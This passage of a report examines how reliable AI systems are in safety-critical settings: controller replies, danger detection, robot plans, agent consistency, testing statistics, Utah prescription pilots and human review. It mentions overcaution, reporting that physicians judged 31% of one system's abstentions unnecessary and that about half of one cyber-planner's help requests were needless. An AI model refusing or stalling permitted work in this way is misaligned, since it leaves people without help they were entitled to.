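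An air traffic controller has to decide what to say as well as understand what others say. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the controller for a real Cessna tour of San Francisco Bay. Each model received the pilot's 36 transmissions one at a time and wrote a reply to each. The researchers varied the instructions, sometimes added a transcript of a different flight as an example, and ran each combination three times.

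GPT-5.5 then rated 4,500 of the 19,440 replies from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. The average was about 4.1 for both callsign handling and conciseness, but only 2.1 for operational correctness. The replies sounded like a controller's, which could make a wrong instruction harder for a pilot to notice.

Part of the low average comes from the choice of models. Six of the nine were fairly small open models, which averaged 1.74 for correctness, while the three commercial models averaged 2.71. GPT-5.4 had the best overall rating but scored only 2.86 for correctness.

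GPT-5.5 also rated more harshly than a human expert, who scored 180 of the same replies about a point higher, averaging 3.79 for correctness against GPT-5.5's 2.89. But the expert could see GPT-5.5's ratings, and no second expert checked the results. GPT-5.5 had rated only the replies most similar to the real controller's in each combination, so the remaining replies may well have been worse.

The models also had no radar picture, live traffic data or current weather. A human controller without these would also have to guess, so the low scores reflect missing information as well as the models' judgement. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what a system connected to live data could do.

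Mistakes accumulated during the conversation. Under the longest and most restrictive instructions, models began to answer "Roger" when the pilot needed a clearance, and once they had, they tended to repeat it. When Ghazanfari and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with the real controller's, the models' later replies became much more like the controller's. An AI system that updates an emergency plan every few hours from its own earlier drafts could have the same problem.

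A drawback of giving models the correct history was that they began to invent values for winds and air pressure settings after seeing them in the real controller's messages. Their average score for avoiding invention fell from 2.9 to 2.4.

The newest commercial models in the test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, come from the first half of 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 might choose better instructions, but neither could account for an aircraft missing from its input.

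### Spotting danger in pilots' radio calls

At airports without a control tower, pilots announce their positions to each other on a shared frequency. *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (2026) tested whether six models could recognise danger in these calls. Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues wrote 94 scenarios for Half Moon Bay Airport in California, 63 of them dangerous and 31 normal. The models read a transcript and a weather report and answered "nominal" or "danger".

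The scores were far higher than in the other two experiments. Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, reached an F1 of 0.964 and classified about 97% of the scenarios correctly. The table gives each model's results with its best combination of examples and instructions.

| Model | Dangers missed, of 63 | False alarms, of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 0 |
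| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 10 |

On these scenarios, GPT-5.4 would do less harm than Qwen if a missed danger were more than eight times as bad as a false alarm, because it missed one fewer danger but raised eight more false alarms. But two-thirds of the scenarios were dangerous, a much higher share than at a real airport. If the true share were 1%, GPT-5.4 would raise about 320 false alarms in 1,000 situations and Qwen about 64. A missed danger would then have to be more than about 1,600 times as bad as a false alarm for GPT-5.4 to do less harm. Even Qwen's positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are correct, would fall from 97% to about 13%.

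The figures also somewhat overstate performance because Darrell and colleagues chose each model's best combination using results from the same 94 scenarios. A poor combination could greatly lower a model's score. Mistral-7B's F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.30 when it received six worked examples and had to reason step by step. Missing none of the 63 dangerous scenarios is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to 5.7%.

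### Why similar-looking tasks give such different scores

Qwen 2.5-7B was the best at spotting danger, but it was also among the open models that averaged 1.74 for correctness as controllers. Performance here therefore depended more on the task than on the model.

One reason is the number of things a model must get right. In the danger test, a program that always answered "danger" would be right 67% of the time. A taxi instruction at Changi can require six items, the type of action and five details. If a model got each item right 85% of the time, independently, the whole answer would be right 38% of the time.

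The information available also differs. The danger transcripts usually contain evidence of the danger. In one published scenario, for example, a pilot says "near midair" over the radio. Recognising danger after the pilots have described it is much easier than working out which instruction would have prevented it.

Programs built for one job can have better information about the traffic. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method*, trained a system by trial and error in simulated airspace. It observes its own aircraft and the three nearest others, and chooses changes of heading, speed and altitude. In the densest traffic, it succeeded 94.1% of the time and had about 59% fewer near mid-air collisions than the next-best method. A failure rate of nearly 6% would be far too high without a controller or another safeguard as backup.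 But the simulations were deliberately crowded, so the rate can't be compared directly with a target set per flight hour.

### Plans that work but cause harm

In 2023, Goecks and Waytowich found that DisasterResponseGPT could draft three emergency plans in seconds and, with a user's feedback, produce a final plan within a few minutes. They tested only one scenario, so their work gives no error rate. In a much larger experiment on plans for robots, there were two distinct kinds of failure that also matter in an evacuation.

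For *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) built 12,279 planning tasks from sources including household activities, social norms and injury records from American emergency departments. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife near a child. Putting it on the table or in a drawer would achieve the goal, but only the drawer keeps it safely out of the child's reach.

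The model receives the relevant facts, such as the child's position, but no list of dangerous actions. A program then goes through the model's plan step by step to check that it is feasible and triggers no danger. The program uses fixed rules, so the result doesn't depend on another AI model's assessment.

Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. These are the results for four of the best planners:

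| Model | Feasible plans | Share of feasible plans that were safe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.6% | About 71% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning setting | 99.5% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 90% | 48.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro almost always produced a workable plan, but more than a quarter of its plans were dangerous. A buyer who tested only feasibility would see almost no difference between the first three models.

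Among open models, larger ones were much better at planning but only slightly better at avoiding danger. To measure the second ability separately, Zhang and colleagues checked whether each plan would trigger a danger even if some of its steps were impossible. They found that

share of safe plans ≈ share of feasible plans × share of plans that avoid danger

From the smallest Llama model to the largest, the share of feasible plans rose from 0.5% to 52.5%, while the share that avoided danger rose only from 41.4% to 52.0%. Multiplying the two shares suggests that plans that were both feasible and safe increased from about 0.2% to 27%. But plans that were feasible and dangerous also increased, from about 0.3% to 25%. This second increase is worrying because staff can carry out a feasible but dangerous plan to the end, whereas they may discover an impossible step when they try it.

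AI models produced safe plans less often when given irrelevant information. Zhang and colleagues added between 2 and 64 unnecessary actions to the options in 50 tasks, and the share of safe plans fell by an average of 18.6 percentage points across seven models. GPT-5-mini still found a feasible plan nearly every time, but its share of safe plans fell by 22.9 points. Emergency operations centres also receive plenty of information irrelevant to the plan at hand.

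These results are strong evidence that a model can be almost perfect at making feasible plans and still miss dangers that follow from the facts it has. They don't show how often models produce dangerous evacuation plans. The researchers selected the harder tasks because other models had failed them. A typical task in the full collection takes only about five steps, and some of the dangers are breaches of social norms, such as interrupting a church service.

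The models tested date from November 2025 or earlier. Three commercial reasoning models avoided danger in 71% to 81% of plans, well above the open models, so improvement is possible. Zhang and colleagues couldn't identify which part of the companies' training produced these higher rates, and any figure for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would be a guess.

### Success once and success every time

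A hospital that asks an AI system twice for tomorrow's bed plan may get one good plan and one bad one. An average success rate doesn't show how often this happens. Suppose systems A and B each produce a workable plan 80% of the time. System A always succeeds in 80 of 100 situations and always fails in the other 20, while system B has an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt in every situation.

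| Result in five attempts at the same plan | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| At least one workable plan | 80% | 99.97% |
| Five workable plans | 80% | 33% |

System B is excellent if staff can recognise a bad plan and have time to try again. Otherwise, it has an 80% chance of giving them a workable plan, the same as system A. But with system A, the hospital may learn which situations to handle without it.

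Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure such differences with the formula

consistency = average of (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed on a given task. System A scores 1 because it does the same thing every time, even when it fails. System B scores 0.36.

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks, five times each. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some software tools fail.

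Across 24 months of releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy. It rose moderately on customer service tasks and hardly at all on general ones. Models handled tool failures well, but many gave different results when instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. That would be a problem in a county where every duty officer phrases a request differently.

The newest models became better at estimating how likely they were to be right. When a model's estimates are accurate, plans given 80% confidence succeed about 80% of the time. But this doesn't always help staff choose which plans to check. If a model succeeds on 80% of its plans and gives every plan 80% confidence, its estimates are accurate on average but give no clue about which plans will fail. On the general tasks, the ability to tell successes from failures didn't noticeably improve, and it got worse in some of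 the latest models.

Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model will be reliable in every way. By the formula, a model with 80% accuracy has a consistency of at least 0.36, and one with 95% accuracy has a consistency of at least 0.81. Near-perfect accuracy therefore guarantees high consistency on the tasks in the test, but the model may still fail when instructions are reworded, and its rare failures may be severe.

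Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score for a similar reason, since an average could hide a few catastrophic actions. Recent models broke fewer rules in the customer service test, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Another language model identified the violations, and only 26 tasks were free of known errors, so these results are better for comparing patterns than for estimating a failure rate.

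### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

The gap between occasional and dependable success also appears in tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the difficulty of software tasks by how long they take human experts. It fits a curve to each model's results to estimate the task lengths at which the model would succeed 50% and 80% of the time.

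GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people 2 hours and 17 minutes, but reached 80% only on tasks that take 25 minutes, according to the forum user tdko. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at a third and gave mixed results on the rest.

Extrapolating from GPT-5's two figures with the same kind of curve gives task lengths of less than four minutes at 95% success and about half a minute at 99%. METR doesn't report a length for 99% because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could change the answer. Even the 80% figure isn't fully independent of the 50% figure, because both come from the same fitted curve (METR, 2026).

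The length of tasks that AI systems can complete has grown quickly. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a length of about 12 hours at 50% success for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the ratio between the lengths at 80% and 50% success were the same as for GPT-5, the length at 80% would be a little over two hours. METR warns that its older set of tasks can't reliably measure lengths above 16 hours.

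The growth rate in the length of tasks AI systems can complete is more certain than the lengths themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. The lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If lengths double every four months, as METR's earlier results suggested, AI systems reach a given task length at 80% success about ten months after they reach it at 50%. At 99% success, the delay would be nearly three years, if the extrapolated curve is right.

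A county can't assume that a model with a 12-hour task length will draft a 12-hour emergency plan correctly half the time, because METR's measure is based on software tasks with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

### The strongest models and work that needs judgement

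Evidence from the second half of 2026 supports the same conclusion. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. The update adds longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although their results on tasks with checkable answers kept improving.

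When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some difficult software tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. But it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and in an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. A flood evacuation plan with the same fault might move the most people per hour but leave the nursing home until last.

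In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met its standard for an employee. That standard may be stricter than a county needs for a first draft, and research work differs from emergency planning. Still, the result is a reason not to treat success at coding as proof of good judgement in other work.

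The experiments on radio messages, controllers' replies and robot plans did not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. These models would probably produce fewer infeasible plans than the models of 2025, but it is much less certain that they would produce fewer dangerous ones. The best planner in the robot experiment produced almost no infeasible plans, yet more than a quarter of its plans could still hurt someone or break a social norm.

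## How much testing would show that a system meets the requirement?

A county can estimate how often a newer model writes dangerous plans by testing it on practice floods. If it runs 100 tests and finds no dangerous plan, the true rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, all 100 tests would be clean about one time in 20, which is unlikely, but not enough to rule out a 3% rate.

The same reasoning works for any number of tests. If a system fails at a rate *e* and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *e* gives, very nearly,

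*e* = 3 / *n*

If a system passes *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Dividing 3 by the required limit therefore gives the number of failure-free tests needed to show that a system meets it. The limits given earlier for the severe-weather assistant and the pilots' radio calls are slightly higher because they come from two-sided intervals, which allow only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.

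| Requirement from an earlier example | Limit on failures | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance recommendations, if staff catch 90% of errors | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| The same recommendations, if nobody checks them | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A given hazard in controllers' text messages to pilots | 1 in 1 million messages | 3 million |
| Accidents to which air traffic management contributes directly | 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour | About 190 million hours |

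European controllers handle very roughly 15 to 20 million flight hours a year. Showing by testing alone that a system meets the last requirement would therefore take ten years or more of all European traffic without one such accident, and those flights would be carrying passengers.

These are minimum numbers. A single failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7 / *n*, so showing a limit of 1 in 1,000 would then take about 4,700 tests. Even a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tests. A county that plans for 4,700 tests and allows one failure would wrongly reject such a system only about 8% of the time.

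### Tests that resemble real use

Rewording the same test scenarios may add little evidence, because a model that misreads a scenario will probably misread many of its rewordings too. If a county wrote 30 flood scenarios and reworded each of them 100 times, the resulting 3,000 tests could be worth little more than 30. That would put the upper limit on the failure rate nearer 10% than 0.1%.

The mix of tests also matters. Software engineers use the term "operational profile" for how often users bring each kind of task to a system. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's reliability as the probability that it completes a stated number of future tasks without failure under a given profile. A score on a fixed set of test questions doesn't provide that probability, because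 the questions may not match what users ask.

Suppose a model writes dangerous plans for 0.1% of minor floods and 5% of major ones. If one test in 20 is a major flood, the overall rate in testing is about 0.35%. If four in five of the county's actual requests are for major floods, the rate in use is about 4%, even though the model's accuracy on each kind of flood is the same as in testing.

### The limits of testing alone

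Two papers from 1993 made the classic case that testing can't establish very low failure rates. One was *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA. By the rule of three, showing that a flight control system fails at most once in a billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take one computer about 340,000 years, or 1,000 computers running at once about 340 years.

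Butler and Finelli argued that running two separately written programs side by side does not avoid the need for this much testing. If each program fails once in 1,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in a million hours. But they said that independence cannot be assumed, and that demonstrating it at such low rates would take as much testing as demonstrating the combined failure rate directly.

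According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure and there is no other evidence about it, the chance that it will run another 1,000 hours without failure is only about 50%. Confidence in a much longer failure-free run has to come from other evidence, such as knowledge of how the developers built the program.

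Current methods combine that kind of knowledge with test results. Suppose two experts each state how many clean tests their confidence in a system's design is worth. A sceptic says none, and an enthusiast says 2,000. After 1,000 real clean tests, the upper limit is 0.3% for the sceptic and 0.1% for the enthusiast, so only the enthusiast would accept that the system meets a limit of 1 in 1,000. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the whole range of such opinions instead of choosing one, and report a range of possible reliabilities. Their method also lets results on one kind of task inform the estimate for related kinds. For example, a county could use a model's results on river floods to help estimate its reliability on coastal floods.

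The range shows how much of a claim depends on judgement. For a limit like 1.55 × 10⁻⁸, nearly all of it would. Littlewood and Strigini had earlier pointed out that a modest number of tests can justify belief in an extremely low failure rate only for someone who more or less believed it already. The method also assumes that each task begins in a new session, and its developers say that work in which one result feeds into the next needs a different approach. A system that revises an evacuation plan every hour from its own earlier draft does that kind of work.

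The 1993 argument is much weaker against the limits that a county or an ambulance service might set, because running 300 or even 3,000 tests is feasible. Scoring the plans would take the most effort. At half an hour per plan, 3,000 plans would take an expert 1,500 hours, or most of a working year.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is testing AI prescriptions in stages. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a Nolla Health app that lets adults get creams and other topical acne treatments without an office visit. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it is issued. In the second stage, the system issues prescriptions without prior approval, and a physician reviews them daily. In the third, physicians review a weekly sample.

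If the physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, the 95% upper limit on the error rate will be 3%. The second stage covers 500 more patients. If the physicians find no errors there either, the limit for all 600 cases will fall to 0.5%. If the service later treated 50,000 people, an error rate of 0.5% would mean 250 wrong prescriptions.

A test with no disagreements is unlikely, though. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. If the true figure is 96%, the chance that they will agree with 100 in a row is less than 2%. Four disagreements in 100 cases would put the upper limit on the disagreement rate at about 9%, and 24 in 600 would put it at about 5.6%.

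A disagreement may not be an error by the AI. In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic's system recommends whether to renew existing prescriptions. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended in the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. After a second physician reviewed the cases the first had queried, 97% of the renewals had approval from at least one of the two. This suggests that some of the original 9% reflected differences between physicians. But reviewing only the queried cases can't lower the figure, because it can't find renewals that the first physician wrongly approved. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

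The severity of disagreements matters more than the agreement rate. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the renewal pilot, reports no serious safety incidents and rates the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. It also notes that outside testers found possible weaknesses when users try to trick the system. The American College of Physicians (ACP) argued in a joint letter to the chair of Utah's medical licensing board that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe for independent use.

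The letter is right about rare cases in particular. Suppose one patient in 200 has a condition that looks like acne but needs different care. The chance that nobody has it is 61% among the first 100 patients and 5% among the first 600. A system that gets every such patient wrong could pass the first stage with a perfect record. For acne creams the planned reviews may still be enough, since a patient can usually stop using a cream that doesn't suit them. The same reviews would be poor evidence for a drug that could do lasting harm after one dose.

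The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has set numerical limits for another company, Legion, whose system renews psychiatric prescriptions. Physicians' rate of agreement with the system must exceed 98% on the first 250 decisions, which they review in advance, and 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. This allows at most four disagreements in the first test and nine in the second. A system with a true disagreement rate of 2% has about a 44% chance of passing the first test, so that test is fairly weak. The second is much stronger, because even a system with a rate of 1.5% would pass it only about 7% of the time.

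### Rare disasters and new model versions

A county has far fewer cases to test on. If it replays 20 major floods from its records and the AI system handles all of them well, the upper limit on the system's failure rate is still 14%. The next flood may also differ from the old ones, because the county has probably built houses, closed roads and raised levees since then. And the records show only what happened under the plan people followed, so reviewers have to estimate how a different plan would have worked.

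Updates to the model weaken the evidence further. The county in the earlier example uses 500 AI-generated plans a year. If its supplier changes the model every three months, each version produces only 125 plans, and a perfect record for one version gives an upper limit of 2.4% on the failure rate. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take six years without an update.

Earlier versions provide some evidence about the current one, but it is hard to know how much. If staff give plans from each version half the weight of plans from the next, the total never exceeds the equivalent of 250 plans, and the upper limit never falls below 1.2%. The county could instead keep each version for longer, though it would miss improvements. It could also run every new version on the same scenarios before using it. This is a good way to find faults an update introduced, but it becomes less reliable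 if developers see the scenarios and adjust the model to them.

A sample of real cases, like the one in Utah's third stage, can reveal a change between tests if the sample is large enough. If physicians review 50 prescriptions a week and an update raises the error rate from 1% to 3%, they still have a 22% chance of finding no errors in a given week. They would probably need several weeks to tell the change from bad luck.

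### Checking every plan by program

A program can check each plan against fixed rules before anyone uses it. For a flood evacuation, the rules might be:

- Every resident on the transport list has a seat.
- Each bus has time to travel from the end of one trip to the start of the next.
- No shelter receives more people than its listed capacity.
- Every vehicle leaves a road at least two hours before water is due to cover it.

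Those rules would reject the double-booked bus and the riverside convoy from the invented flood plan. The county doesn't have to estimate how often the model makes faults like these, because the program checks every plan in full. The rules also work the same way after a model update. A small checking program is easier to test than a language model, and engineers can sometimes prove some of its properties mathematically, as they did for parts of ACAS X.

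The program can't find a fault that no rule covers, and it doesn't check whether its data is correct. If the list gives the school 400 places instead of 150, a plan that sends 300 people there will pass. The program will also miss a nursing home that isn't on the transport list. Zhang and colleagues could use a program to find dangerous robot plans because they had first written down what counted as dangerous in each task, but a county may not know all the dangers in a real flood.

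Suppose 20% of drafts contain a serious fault and 70% of the faulty drafts break one of the rules. The program rejects 14 drafts in 100, and six of the remaining 86 still have a serious fault. The share of faulty plans falls from 20% to about 7%, which is still too high to use the plans without further checks. The county also has to test the model and program together to measure the actual share.

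### Simulations, narrower uses and fallbacks

Simulation can provide thousands of tests overnight. If a system plans for 3,000 simulated floods without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.1%, but only for floods like those in the simulator. If simulated roads never close without warning, the tests provide no evidence about how the system plans when a real one does. In cybersecurity, *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) points out that accurate simulators are rarely available, and that a standard one, CAGE-2, covers only about 20 actions by attackers and defenders.

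Exercises with real staff can reveal problems that a simulator would probably miss, such as the shelter's keys being with someone on holiday, but a county can hold only a few. After three exercises without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 63%. A county should therefore use exercises to find faults, not as evidence that the failure rate is low.

Restricting what a system may do reduces the harm it can cause and the range of cases to test. Nolla Health's system can choose only from approved treatments, and it doesn't handle severe acne or oral drugs. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company can't use its exemption for services outside its proposal, and all parties must sign any change to the proposal. Legion's system can't change doses or start new drugs, and it must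 pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

An emergency manager could likewise let an AI system choose among 12 evacuation routes that engineers have inspected, but not invent new ones. The system could still choose badly, and the best route on the day might not be among the 12. But staff could test each of the 12 under many flood conditions, which they could never do for every possible route.

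A county can also keep a simpler plan ready and switch to it when the AI-generated plan fails a check or arrives too late. For example, it might have a fixed plan that evacuates one zone at a time, more slowly than necessary. If 5% of AI-generated plans are dangerous, the check catches 90% of those and the fixed plan is itself dangerous 1% of the time, the combined rate is

0.05 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.01 ≈ 0.5%

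Almost all of the remaining risk comes from dangerous plans that the check misses, so the county should focus most of its testing on the check. The calculation also assumes that the fixed plan is no worse on days when the AI system fails. That may be wrong if both use the same flood map, which is the same objection Butler and Finelli raised.

### Abstaining when unsure

A system can also abstain, withholding an answer and asking for help when it has reason to doubt its output. Doctronic's system declined to recommend renewal in 28% of cases. Physicians agreed with the system's decision in 69% of the cases it passed to them and considered the other 31% overly cautious. A system can therefore abstain unnecessarily, and it can also fail to abstain when it should. A system that never answered would make no errors, so a requirement has to limit how often a system abstains as well as how often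 it is wrong.

Two methods for planning the response to a cyberattack try to limit errors in this way or by choosing between several answers. Cyberattacks resemble other emergencies because staff have partial information and a delay of minutes can let the attack spread. Both methods target hallucinated actions, which sound plausible but bring recovery no closer, such as patching a weakness that the system doesn't have.

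### The 2025 method: choosing between three actions

Hammar and colleagues trained a small language model on data from 68,000 incidents and gave it access to current information about threats. It tracks six parts of a recovery, from containing the attack to restoring services. At each step, the model proposes three actions, simulates the rest of the recovery after each one and picks the action predicted to lead to the shortest recovery.

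They prove that this choice avoids hallucinated actions if at least one of the three is useful, the model runs enough simulations and

*δ* > 2*ηR*(*R*′ + 1)

*δ* is the smallest amount by which any useful action shortens the recovery, and *η* measures how far the model's predictions are from what would really happen, on a scale from 0 to 2. *R* is the longest expected recovery in reality, and *R*′ is the longest that the model predicts. *δ*, *R* and *R*′ are measured in actions. If both recoveries take at most ten actions and every useful action saves one, *η* has to be below 1/220. This means the model could assign no more than about 0.2% of its probability to the wrong outcomes. That standard would be very hard to meet for an attack that staff don't yet fully understand.

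The method can also fail because all three actions are hallucinated. If each action independently has a probability *h* of being hallucinated, the chance of this is *h*³. Hammar and colleagues estimated *h* from 30 actions, which leaves a margin of error of about 28 percentage points at 99% confidence. If three of the 30 were hallucinated, *h* could be as high as 38% and *h*³ about 5%, instead of the 0.1% calculated from the observed rate of 10%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 23,000 checked actions.

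In tests, the share of hallucinated actions stayed below the theoretical limit. But as the model considered more actions, the share fell roughly linearly, while the limit fell exponentially. Hammar and colleagues conclude that the proof's conditions probably didn't fully hold. They expected this because they ran only three simulations per action to save time. Shared mistakes could be another reason, since a model that misreads a log may propose three actions based on the same misreading.

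Across 25 incidents from published data, the method took an average of 13.5 actions to recover, compared with 16.2 for Gemini 2.5, the best of three much larger models from 2025. It failed to complete the recovery 3.0% of the time, against 3.3% for Gemini 2.5, a difference well within the variation between runs. The evidence that the method reduces the number of actions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it prevents failed recoveries.

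### The 2026 method: abstaining when predictions disagree

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, added abstention. The model again proposes three actions and predicts how long recovery would take after each. The system then calculates

consistency = exp(−0.9 × variance of the three predictions)

and acts only if the result is above 0.9. If the predictions are 5, 5 and 5.5 further actions, the consistency is 0.95 and the system recommends the action with the shortest predicted recovery. If they are 5, 5 and 6, the consistency is 0.82 and it abstains. It then gets feedback, for instance from an expert or a virtual copy of the network, and the model proposes three new actions.

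Hammar and colleagues collected 100 cases in which the system would have picked a hallucinated action, then set the threshold high enough to block nearly all of them. If future cases come independently from the same mix, the chance that a hallucinated action gets through is at most 5%.

This limit applies to the share of hallucinated actions that pass. The share of recommendations that are hallucinated can be higher or lower. Suppose 200 of 1,000 proposed actions are hallucinated, and ten of them (5%) pass. If the system also passes 720 of the 800 useful actions, about 1.4% of its recommendations are hallucinated. If it passes only 90 useful actions, the share is 10%.

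On the same number of incidents, average recovery fell to 12 actions. The share of hallucinated actions was 2% with abstention and 6% without it. That is a clear benefit, but smaller than the 5% limit might suggest, because blocking 95% of the hallucinated actions would have reduced the share from 6% to 0.3% if nothing else changed. The limit may not hold for actions proposed after feedback, because these no longer come from the same distribution as the 100 original cases. The system asked for feedback 2.2 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary.

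Hammar and colleagues suggest a low threshold for hallucination risk when responses are automated and a higher one when the system only advises. An emergency manager could apply the same idea to a flood plan, but it would be harder to obtain 100 checked failures from comparable floods, and an unprecedented flood would break the assumption behind the 5% limit. The experiments also supplied feedback explaining why each rejected action would or wouldn't work. In a flood, somebody would have to work that out during the response.

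Consistency also can't reveal a mistake that all three predictions share. The definition of a hallucinated action doesn't cover one that speeds up recovery but does harm elsewhere, such as shutting down a hospital's patient records to stop an attack. The 2026 method can include extra rules, such as requiring certain services to stay available, but somebody has to think of them in advance. In their 2025 paper, Hammar and colleagues advise that in most cases a person should validate the recommended actions before anyone carries them out.

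## Does having a person check the plan close the gap?

Checking one action in response to a cyberattack may take a few minutes. But an AI-generated evacuation plan can contain 60 statements, and at two minutes each, checking them all takes two hours. If floodwater is due in 90 minutes, one person can't finish in time.

Three people could check the plan in 40 minutes by taking 20 statements each. But each person would see only a third of the plan, so they might miss a conflict between two statements, such as one bus assigned to two routes. A checking program can find many of these conflicts, but the emergency operations centre still needs three people who are free from more urgent work.

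### When checking takes longer than writing

A planner who could write the plan without AI in *W* minutes can compare that with the time an AI draft takes. Let the draft take *A* minutes to produce and contain *n* statements, each of which takes *v* minutes to check. If a share *e* of the statements is wrong and each correction takes *r* minutes, the AI saves time when

*A* + *nv* + *ner* < *W*

Suppose it takes five minutes to get an AI draft containing 60 statements, each statement takes two minutes to check, 2% of them are wrong, and each error takes ten minutes to correct. The total is then 5 + 120 + 12 = 137 minutes. A planner who could write the plan in 100 minutes should do that instead, while one who would need four hours saves about an hour and 40 minutes by using the draft.

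This comparison assumes that nobody checks the handwritten plan. Planners partly check their work by looking up many facts as they write, but they still make mistakes. If the service would give both plans the same two-hour check, the checking time cancels out and the AI draft usually takes less time overall. Checking each statement in 30 seconds would also cut the AI draft's total time from 137 minutes to 47.

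Trials with doctors suggest that the time saved by using a language model can be small. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors spent an average of 519 seconds on a case with a language model and 565 seconds without one. That difference could be due to chance. In a later trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer than those without it, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

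Many businesses avoid most of this work by checking a sample. A shop that has AI write 10,000 product descriptions would need 333 hours to check them all at two minutes each, but only ten hours to check 300 at random. If six of the 300 are wrong, the error rate for the whole batch is probably between 0.7% and 4.3%. The shop can publish the rest and correct errors when customers complain.

The shop can use the sample to estimate roughly how many errors to expect, but nearly all of them remain in place. If a plan of 60 statements contains one dangerous error, an emergency manager who checks six statements at random has a 10% chance of finding it. Since the manager may have no chance to correct it later, someone has to check every statement that could get a person hurt, and do so before the buses leave.

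### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Even a complete check only helps if the checker notices the errors. Researchers have tested this by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice.

In a 2025 study, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. Half could consult error-free recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average diagnostic accuracy of 84.9% with the error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the gap came entirely from the three cases with errors, accuracy on those cases was about 28 points lower. NEJM Clinician's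 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants chose to consult the model.

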